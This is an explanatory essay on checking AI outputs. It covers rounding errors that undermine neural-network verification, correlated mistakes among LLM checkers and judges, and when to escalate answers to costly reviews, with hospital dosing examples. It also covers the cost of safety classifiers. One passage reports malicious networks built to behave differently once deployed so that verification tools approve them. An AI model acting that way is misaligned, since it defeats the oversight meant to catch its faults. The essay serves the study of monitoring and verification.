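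A small network with a narrow task is a better candidate, because software can sometimes prove facts about its behavior. A typical proof shows that small changes to an image never change the label the network gives it. But the original label may be wrong, so the proof doesn't show that the network is correct.

Even a valid proof may not apply to the network that runs. Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. Under one common way of storing and rounding numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the hardware and even between runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response. All the verification tools they tested approved networks that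 behaved differently once deployed.

Those networks were deliberately malicious, but rounding can also break a property by accident. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. Engineers can try to verify the running code, or use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. These methods might one day support a claim of perfection for a small network and a precisely stated property.

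That would still leave out most of the checkers people want to use. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical components require a near-complete understanding of their behavior, which they consider infeasible for AI. A more realistic option is to estimate how often a network fails. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this by combining a bound on the network's error rate with data from its operation. This gives a failure rate, so the network serves as channel A, and channel B has to be something simpler.

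### Repeating the same check

Running a check several times and accepting only answers that pass every time would improve reliability very quickly if the checks were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows why the improvement may be slower. Some wrong answers are easy to spot, while others pass nearly every time. The first check removes most of the easy ones, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly ones those checks are also likely to miss.

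In Han's main example, half of all answers are wrong, and the checker never rejects a correct one. A check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table shows what happens to 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. Reliability is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which equals 100% minus the residual error.

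| Number of checks | Wrong answers left, if checks are independent | Wrong answers left, Han's model | Reliability, if independent | Reliability, Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

In Han's model, the first check lets through 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the second 51% and the fifth 74%. Assuming that the checks are independent would therefore underestimate the error rate after five checks by a factor of 20. Reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would take 23 independent checks, but about 20 million under Han's model. This is a good reason to doubt Watts and Sokol's estimate that such an error rate would cost only 109 to 160 times as much as no checking.

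If some errors fool the checker every time, there is also a ceiling on reliability. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct before any checks and *b* the share of wrong answers that always pass. However many checks there are, reliability cannot exceed

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

For the hospital's model, *p* is 95%. If a tenth of its errors always pass the checker, the residual error cannot fall below about 0.5%, even if the checker raises no false alarms.

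More checks can make the accepted answers less reliable, because real checkers also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability is 69.0% after one check, peaks at 78.7% after five and falls to 62.3% after twenty. By the sixth check, the remaining wrong answers are so persuasive that 78% of them pass, compared with 76% of the remaining correct ones. By then the checks have also rejected more than four-fifths of the correct answers.

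Han seems too optimistic in suggesting that false alarms do not reduce reliability if the model writes a new answer after each rejection. If the new answers contain the same mix of correct and wrong ones and have to pass the same checks, retrying makes the system more likely to return an answer but does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

A hospital could test for this problem by running the checker twice on each of a sample of its model's known errors. If 30% pass a single check, 9% would pass both if the checks were independent. If 15.3% pass both instead, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were barely enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, although the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. With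 50 verdicts per answer, the difference was clear.

Han tested the model only on simulated data, and the model describes each wrong answer only by its chance of passing a check. Correlations in real systems can be higher than 0.3. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different answers to the same question, which made eight answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. Where the correlation is high, Han recommends spending money on a different kind of check instead of more repetitions. If a language model has approved a dose five times from the same notes, a sixth reading will probably add little, but a blood test might still reveal that the dose is too high.

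## Do the checker and the model make the same mistakes?

The checker and the model do share some mistakes. Programmers working independently make some of the same errors, and language models from rival companies often choose the same wrong answer. A hospital that adds a second model to check its first therefore gets less protection than it would if the two models' errors were independent. The research below tries to measure how much less, and whether a well-chosen checker can recover some of the lost protection.

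### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption behind N-version programming that separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

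Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The common faults turned up at both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them.

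The faults suggest a better explanation, which is that some cases are harder than others and everyone tends to get the hard ones wrong. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180. The students also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

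Testing may make this worse. Usually only one programmer makes a slip such as a mistyped variable, and a compiler or routine test is likely to catch it. A misconception that many programmers share is also likely to affect whoever writes the tests. The faults that survive testing would then mostly be shared ones. Knight and Leveson later pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that two programs can also fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Comparing the programs' code for identical mistakes would therefore miss part of the problem.

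Three programs were still much better than one. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million inputs, almost 40 times less often than it did. Multiplying failure rates would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of redundancy.

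Avižienis and former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, had also found that the programs did not fail independently. In that experiment, voting among three programs cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson claimed to have shown only that independence failed for one particular problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software has to meet.

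### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have more in common than the 27 students did, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same text from the web. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

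Two models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But an adjudicator that accepts an answer when two models agree will accept a shared error whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. In the larger set, each of these raised agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

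Shared errors also distort judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that high accuracy doesn't inflate. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two such models instead match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking the models' confidence into account.

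They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to hard questions in 14 subjects, without the official answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of these higher scores are deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

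Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The comparison doesn't show that rising capability causes this, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, a second model is least likely to notice the errors that the best models still make.

### Nine judges with two votes between them

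One possible remedy is to use a panel of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said.

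Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges, and the average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. For this panel that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/*r*, or about 2.6 votes.

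All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their votes had been independent. An adjudicator that accepted only unanimous answers would therefore reject about two thirds of the items and still be wrong on 9% of the rest. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% to 77.7%.

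Whether one sentence follows from another is partly a matter of opinion, which might explain some of the models' agreement. But the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with definite right answers. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on sentence tasks like these. When the models' votes were combined using a method that, like Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, the panel scored 70.7%, less than with a simple majority vote.

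### A test for shared errors without an answer key

All of these measurements need the correct answers, which a hospital doesn't have for the cases it most wants to check. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a way to measure part of the shared error without the correct answers. Their test uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

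Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The tester can spot those six without an answer key, and so knows that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so without the key the tester can't tell these pairs from ones that both models judged correctly. Gorbett and colleagues call the detectable part the *consistency floor* and prove that no method can establish a higher minimum from unlabelled verdicts alone.

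They tried the test on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to the answer "yes", and separately with a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether a claim is true. The models' own answers were heavily biased towards "yes", so they often contradicted themselves. As a result, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. After they removed that bias, it accounted for 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims in each pair, the share fell as low as 5% on one dataset. The test therefore works worst on checkers that developers have trained to be consistent, and a low result doesn't mean that two models share few errors.

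A hospital could use the same idea by asking both models, in separate sessions, whether a dose is safe for a patient and whether it is unsafe. Somebody would have to write the pairs of claims carefully, because the guarantee no longer holds if both claims in a pair can be true.

Gorbett and colleagues then used labelled data to test whether pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helps. They tried two kinds of probe, which differ in how they draw the line between true and false. False agreement here is the share of false claims that both models accept.

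| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, mixing families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement, which rose slightly with one probe. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which put the mixed pairs at a disadvantage. Without those models, false agreement with one probe was still 9.8% for mixed pairs and 8.9% for same-family pairs, and with the other it was 8.4% for both.

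The covariance formula for joint failure explains why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, for a pair from the same family, that rises to 9.8%. With a correlation of 0.26, for a pair from different families, it is 8.2%. But if the partner from another family is a little worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the total is 9.5%, and nearly all the benefit of diversity is gone. A partner from the same family that accepts only 10% would give 6.3%, even with the higher correlation.

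Replacing the models' answers with mass-mean probes had the same effect. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because accuracy improved; the errors were about as correlated as before. Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families is very little help in predicting how often they will falsely agree.

### Why other studies recommend a checker from another family

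Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured each checker's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before the check. In the earlier hospital example, a check that raises this share from 95% to 98.9% has a gain of 3.9 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the other model's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

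Both results can be right because the checkers had different jobs. Lu and colleagues gave the checker another model's worked solution. If the solution contains a mistake the checker would also have made, every step looks natural to the checker. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both models judged short claims that neither had written, so there was no familiar reasoning to mislead them. The researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges the other's work, but they didn't test that case.

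The comparisons also differ. The clearest gap in Lu and colleagues' results is between a model that checks itself and a checker from another family, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared two models from one family with two from different families. Self-checking is at a particular disadvantage because two of the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already checked their own work while solving in 96% and 73% of answers, respectively, which left little for a second check to find. Some of the advantage of checking across families may also come from the answers rather than the checker, because many of the answers a strong model checks from other families come from weaker models and have more room for improvement.

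Even with worked solutions, a checker is not always better at finding mistakes by another developer's model than its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own answers, as one would expect, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers and was better at finding its own mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). That is a useful gain for the same number of reviews, but it may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison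 was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Reviews by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than Claude's.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because the program that scored the reviews may have missed some of the errors Claude found. It relied partly on matching Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. By the program's count, the mixed pair still overlooked 65 of the 150 errors, compared with about 54 if the two reviews had been independent.

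### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

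Averaged across the problems, a single remaining program had an 88% chance of passing every test. A majority vote of three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was only 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, but changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. The choice of models mattered most. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 98% on its own and 97% in a vote with its strongest partner, GPT-4.1-mini.

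The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault: they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. One fault had made programs fail on different inputs, whereas in 1986 different faults had made programs fail on the same input. To find out whether two programs can catch each other's failures, a tester therefore has to run both and count how often they fail on the same input.

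Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were more alike. The studies used different measures, and two models can fail the same test without choosing the same wrong option. Many of the weaker models also made simple errors that the strongest avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, which alone would make the weaker models' failures overlap. It is probably too early to say that models' errors become more alike on every kind of task as the models get stronger.

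### What might reduce shared errors

The evidence is strongest for using a more accurate checker. Accuracy accounted for nearly all of the improvement Gorbett and colleagues measured, and in the experiments with judges and code, the best single model did about as well as the group or better. But finding the best model takes labelled cases. Accuracy also doesn't make errors independent, so the remaining mistakes may be harder for any second model to catch.

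Using a different model as the checker is worth trying, particularly in place of a model that checks its own reasoning, but whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each company carried 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. A hospital would do better to test its own model and checker together on its own cases, though this takes a lot of cases. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 cases with known answers contain about 50 errors. If the checker accepts ten of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

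The case for giving the checker different evidence is still mostly theoretical. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least on questions of fact, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. A drug database or a new blood test supplies knowledge that both models may lack, and it doesn't share their training. None of the experiments above gave the checker such a source, so they don't measure how much shared error it would remove. The same reasoning supports giving the checker tools, which usually produce more reliable results, but tools can also fail together, as when the two Lean kernels accepted the same false proof.

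Changing how the checker receives the task has the weakest support. Rewording the instructions left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Song hid the original request from the reviewers, which seemed to help the two weaker models slightly and the strongest not at all, but nobody tested whether these differences were due to chance. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that first planned a list of questions to check had a recall of 59% instead of 55%, with no loss of specificity. This is a small but real improvement in self-checking, and it doesn't show whether a second model would have missed the same errors.

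## When is a costlier check worth the money and the delay?

A blood test or a specialist's review can catch errors that a model and its checker share, but no hospital could pay for one on every answer. A more realistic plan is to run a cheap check on every answer and save the expensive one for cases where it is likely to change the decision. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) identified those cases in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*.

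### Accept, reject or escalate

Suppose the cheap check gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 instead of a verdict. The score is *calibrated* if it equals the probability that the answer is correct, so 90% of answers with a calibrated score of 0.9 are correct. The adjudicator can accept an answer, reject it and use the fallback, or escalate it to a check so reliable that its verdict counts as the truth.

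Say that an escalation costs 1 unit, which might be half an hour of a pharmacist's time. Accepting a wrong dose costs 50 units. Rejecting a correct dose costs 4, because the patient gets a standard dose that is slightly worse. If the score is *w*, the average cost of each option is:

- accept: 50 × (1 − *w*)
- reject: 4 × *w*
- escalate: 1, whatever the score

Accepting is cheaper than escalating when the score *w* is above 0.98, and rejecting is cheaper than escalating when *w* is below 0.25. Between those thresholds, the adjudicator should escalate. For example, accepting an answer with a score of 0.9 costs 5 units on average, five times the price of a review.

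Two thresholds are enough because, as the score rises, the expected loss falls for accepting, rises for rejecting and stays the same for escalating. Each option therefore has the lowest expected loss over one unbroken range of scores. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no rule based only on a calibrated score can do better than two thresholds. They assign losses to error rates instead of individual errors, but the comparison works the same way.

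If a wrong acceptance costs 1,000 units, the upper threshold rises to 0.999. The lower one stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the costs of a review and a wrong rejection. Raising the upper threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 could be expensive if most of the model's good answers score between those values. It also requires much more evidence of calibration. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 3,000 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

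The thresholds also depend on the price of a review. With the original costs of 50 and 4, doubling the price to 2 units moves the thresholds to 0.96 and 0.5. At about 3.7 units, the thresholds meet at a score of 0.93, and escalation is never worthwhile above that price.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in ten, an escalation costs 1 + 5 × (1 − *w*) on average. The upper threshold barely changes, but the lower one rises from 0.25 to 0.67. When an answer is very doubtful, going straight to the fallback is safer than a review that might let it through.

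### Calibrated scores that save nothing

If a model is right 95% of the time, a checker that scores every answer 0.95 is perfectly calibrated. But 0.95 lies between the thresholds, so the adjudicator would escalate every answer, which would cost 1,000 units for 1,000 answers.

Now suppose another calibrated checker gives 900 of the answers a score of 0.995 and the other 100 a score of 0.545. The average score is still 0.95. The adjudicator accepts the 900, of which 4.5 are wrong on average, and escalates the 100. The total cost is 4.5 × 50 + 100 = 325 units, about a third as much as before. Kiyani and colleagues use the term *sharpness* for the tendency of scores to be close to 0 or 1. With sharp scores, the adjudicator can settle many cases without a review.

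Real scores can be both vague and badly calibrated. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. For Qwen3-0.6B, this score was close to calibrated on school mathematics problems. On medical exam questions, however, accuracy hardly varied with the score unless all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. With the costs above, a hospital should review every answer from that model.

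### Setting the thresholds during use

Few hospitals could put a price on every kind of error, and few have a calibrated score. Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that needs neither. The operator sets two limits instead. One is the share of wrong answers that the adjudicator may accept without an expensive check, and the other is the share of correct answers that it may reject without one. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

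1. The cheap check scores an answer.
2. If the score lies between the current thresholds, the expensive check decides.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the adjudicator accepts the answer, and if it is below the lower one, the adjudicator rejects it. However, it sends a small random share of these confident cases to the expensive check anyway.
4. When the expensive check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and otherwise lowers it a little. Correct answers move the lower threshold in the opposite way.

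With a limit of 15% on wrong acceptances, each upward step is 0.85 of a basic step and each downward step is 0.15. The steps balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. If only one in 20 confident cases gets the expensive check, the algorithm multiplies the step from each of those cases by 20 to make up for the unchecked ones.

The random checks are necessary because the adjudicator otherwise gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Suppose the developer updates the hospital's model, and the new version makes mistakes so plausible that they score 0.99. Without random checks, the adjudicator would accept them all and the threshold would never change.

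The algorithm is proven to keep error rates near their limits, whatever questions arrive and however poor the cheap check is, but the guarantee is loose. With a basic step of 0.01 and random checks on one in 20 confident cases, the proven bound (at 95% confidence) is still about 15 percentage points above the limit after 10,000 wrong answers. A hospital whose model is wrong 5% of the time would need 200,000 cases to produce that many errors. In the experiments, the error rates settled much closer to the limits. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, so the error rate in a children's ward could be far higher.

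Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, with both error limits set to the same value. A language model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit often made the puzzle impossible to finish.

| Error limits | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
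| Expensive check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With limits of 1%, the system used 46% fewer expensive checks than checking every digit and solved almost as many puzzles. The first two checks per puzzle added about 8.5 percentage points to the share of puzzles solved, while the last two and a half added only 1.1. Whether those last checks are worthwhile depends on how much an unsolved puzzle matters.

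The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When every answer got an expensive check, the system used 2.8 checks per problem and solved 63.5%. With 2 checks per problem, 29% fewer, it solved 60%. The cheap scores were less decisive on these problems, so accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of expensive checks.

Researchers call the broader problem *learning to defer*. Early methods, from 2018 onwards, trained a model and its deferral rule together on a fixed set of labelled cases. Later methods learn a deferral rule for an existing model, which suits a hospital that buys its model from a supplier.

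Saketos and colleagues study a system that, like Selective Strong Verification, learns during use and finds out whether an answer was right only by escalating it. For each score, their method assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, so it escalates often at first and less often as evidence builds up. It makes no random checks. A version that used the average accuracy so far did worse, because a few lucky answers early on could make its estimate too high. It would then accept later answers with the same score and get no further feedback to correct the estimate. On the medical questions, treating the raw score as calibrated led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method.

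This approach assumes that a given score always corresponds to the same accuracy. Once the system has enough evidence to accept answers with a certain score, it may stop reviewing them and miss a decline in accuracy after a model update. A hospital that expects updates would be safer with random checks.

### Typical delay and average delay

Suppose a model takes 0.8 seconds to answer, a checker takes 0.2 seconds, and the adjudicator sends 10% of cases to a pharmacist who needs 30 minutes. Nine in ten answers arrive after 1 second, and the rest after 1,801 seconds. The median delay is 1 second, but the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,801 = 181 seconds.

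No patient waits close to the three-minute mean, but the mean is still useful for planning. Making the checker twice as fast would cut it by 0.1 seconds, while escalating 9% of cases instead of 10% would cut it by 18 seconds. A hospital that wants to know how bad the long waits are should also look at a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is 30 minutes here.

Automatic checks also have long waits. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, reports the median as its main measure of delay because the delay in the slowest tenth of checks comes mostly from pauses before retrying a request to the model's provider.

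### Where to put the check

The delay that a check adds depends on when it runs. The table uses the same 0.8-second model and 0.2-second checker.

| Arrangement | When the answer arrives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 1.0 second | Time to wait for both |
| In parallel | About 0.8 seconds | A check that can start without the answer |
| During generation | A little over 0.8 seconds, with the first words sooner | An answer that the checker can judge in pieces |
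| After release | 0.8 seconds, with the verdict at 1.0 second | An action that the system can undo |

The pharmacists' program can do most of its work while the model is still running. It can calculate the highest permitted dose from the patient's notes, which leaves only a comparison of two numbers at the end. A trusted model that produces its own dose can do the same. A checker that reads the model's reasoning can't start until the model has produced some.

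Checking during generation works for long text. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated answers of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, each roughly a sentence, with a checker that took 36 milliseconds per call. One check at the end added 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model after every piece added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Letting the model generate the next piece during each check added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the checker couldn't keep up with the model, and the added delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies the same principle to single tokens, where a check adds no delay if it finishes before the next token is ready.

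Checking an answer sentence by sentence mainly lets the user start reading earlier. At 40 tokens per second, a user would wait about 4 seconds for the whole answer and its check, but only about 0.3 seconds for a checked first sentence. But each answer then gives the checker many chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues' checker found 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. It looked for harmful content, which may be obvious early on, whereas a wrong diagnosis may not appear until the last line.

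A system can safely release an output before checking it only while it can still undo the resulting action. A pharmacy could start preparing a syringe as soon as the model proposes a dose, because staff can throw the syringe away if the check fails. They can't take back an injection, so the verdict has to arrive before the nurse injects the dose, though the explanation can come later. In *Protect* (2025), a system that checks inputs for businesses, the verdict on a text takes a median of 65 milliseconds, and the system acts on it while the checker is still generating the explanation.

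### Deadlines and review queues

If a check might finish too late, the designer has to decide in advance what happens at the deadline. Black-Box Simplex, for example, keeps its old plan, which has already passed the check. A hospital could do something similar for a patient with sepsis by giving the standard dose immediately and allowing the pharmacist 30 minutes to decide whether the next dose should follow the model's proposal. Because the patient is already being treated, the review delays only a possible improvement.

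A slow check may be worth little where there is no safe default. A payment that has to clear within seconds can't wait 30 minutes for a person. Accepting every answer whose check runs late is also risky, because the hardest cases may take longest to check and would then go through unchecked.

Escalated cases also wait for each other. Suppose one pharmacist can review two cases an hour on average, and the model handles 18 cases an hour. If the adjudicator escalates 10% of them, the pharmacist gets 1.8 cases an hour and is busy 90% of the time. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average time from escalation to decision is the average review time divided by the share of time the pharmacist is free. That gives 30 / 0.1 = 300 minutes, or five hours. If the adjudicator escalates 10.5% instead, the pharmacist is free only 5.5% of the time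 and the average rises to about nine hours.

How much an escalation delays other work depends on how many other cases the system escalates. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes this point about people who review AI-written drafts. Extra time spent on one draft brings the reviewers closer to capacity and makes every other task wait longer, so the level of risk that justifies a review should rise when they are busy. For clinicians who are already overworked, even the first escalations could cause long delays.

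Saketos and colleagues calculate how the threshold for escalation should change with the length of the queue. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds. A case that joins an empty queue waits just under two rounds on average, which adds about 0.06 to the penalty for review. Escalation is then worthwhile if the answer has less than a 69% chance of being right. If five cases are already waiting, a new case waits about 16 rounds, which adds 0.48, so escalation is worthwhile only below 27%. These figures count only the new case's own wait. The best rule escalates even less, because each new case may also delay later ones.

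Lowering the threshold on busy days keeps the queue under control, but the system then accepts riskier answers. If the hospital has a safe fallback, it could reject the doubtful answers instead. Otherwise it may have to hire more reviewers, since no threshold can make up for having too few.

### What production checkers cost

Most published measurements come from systems that check for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons, rather than for wrong answers. They still give a good idea of what it costs to check everything a large model writes.

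Anthropic's first published system used separate language models to check users' requests and the model's replies. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these checks added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

One way to cut the cost is to use a cheap check to select which cases also get an expensive one. If the cheap check costs *a*, the expensive check costs *b*, and a share *p* of cases gets both, the average cost is *a* + *pb*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything,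 and the cheap check accounted for 77% of it.

Anthropic therefore replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which uses numbers the model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a simple probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. Probes can also be reasonably accurate. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that they performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

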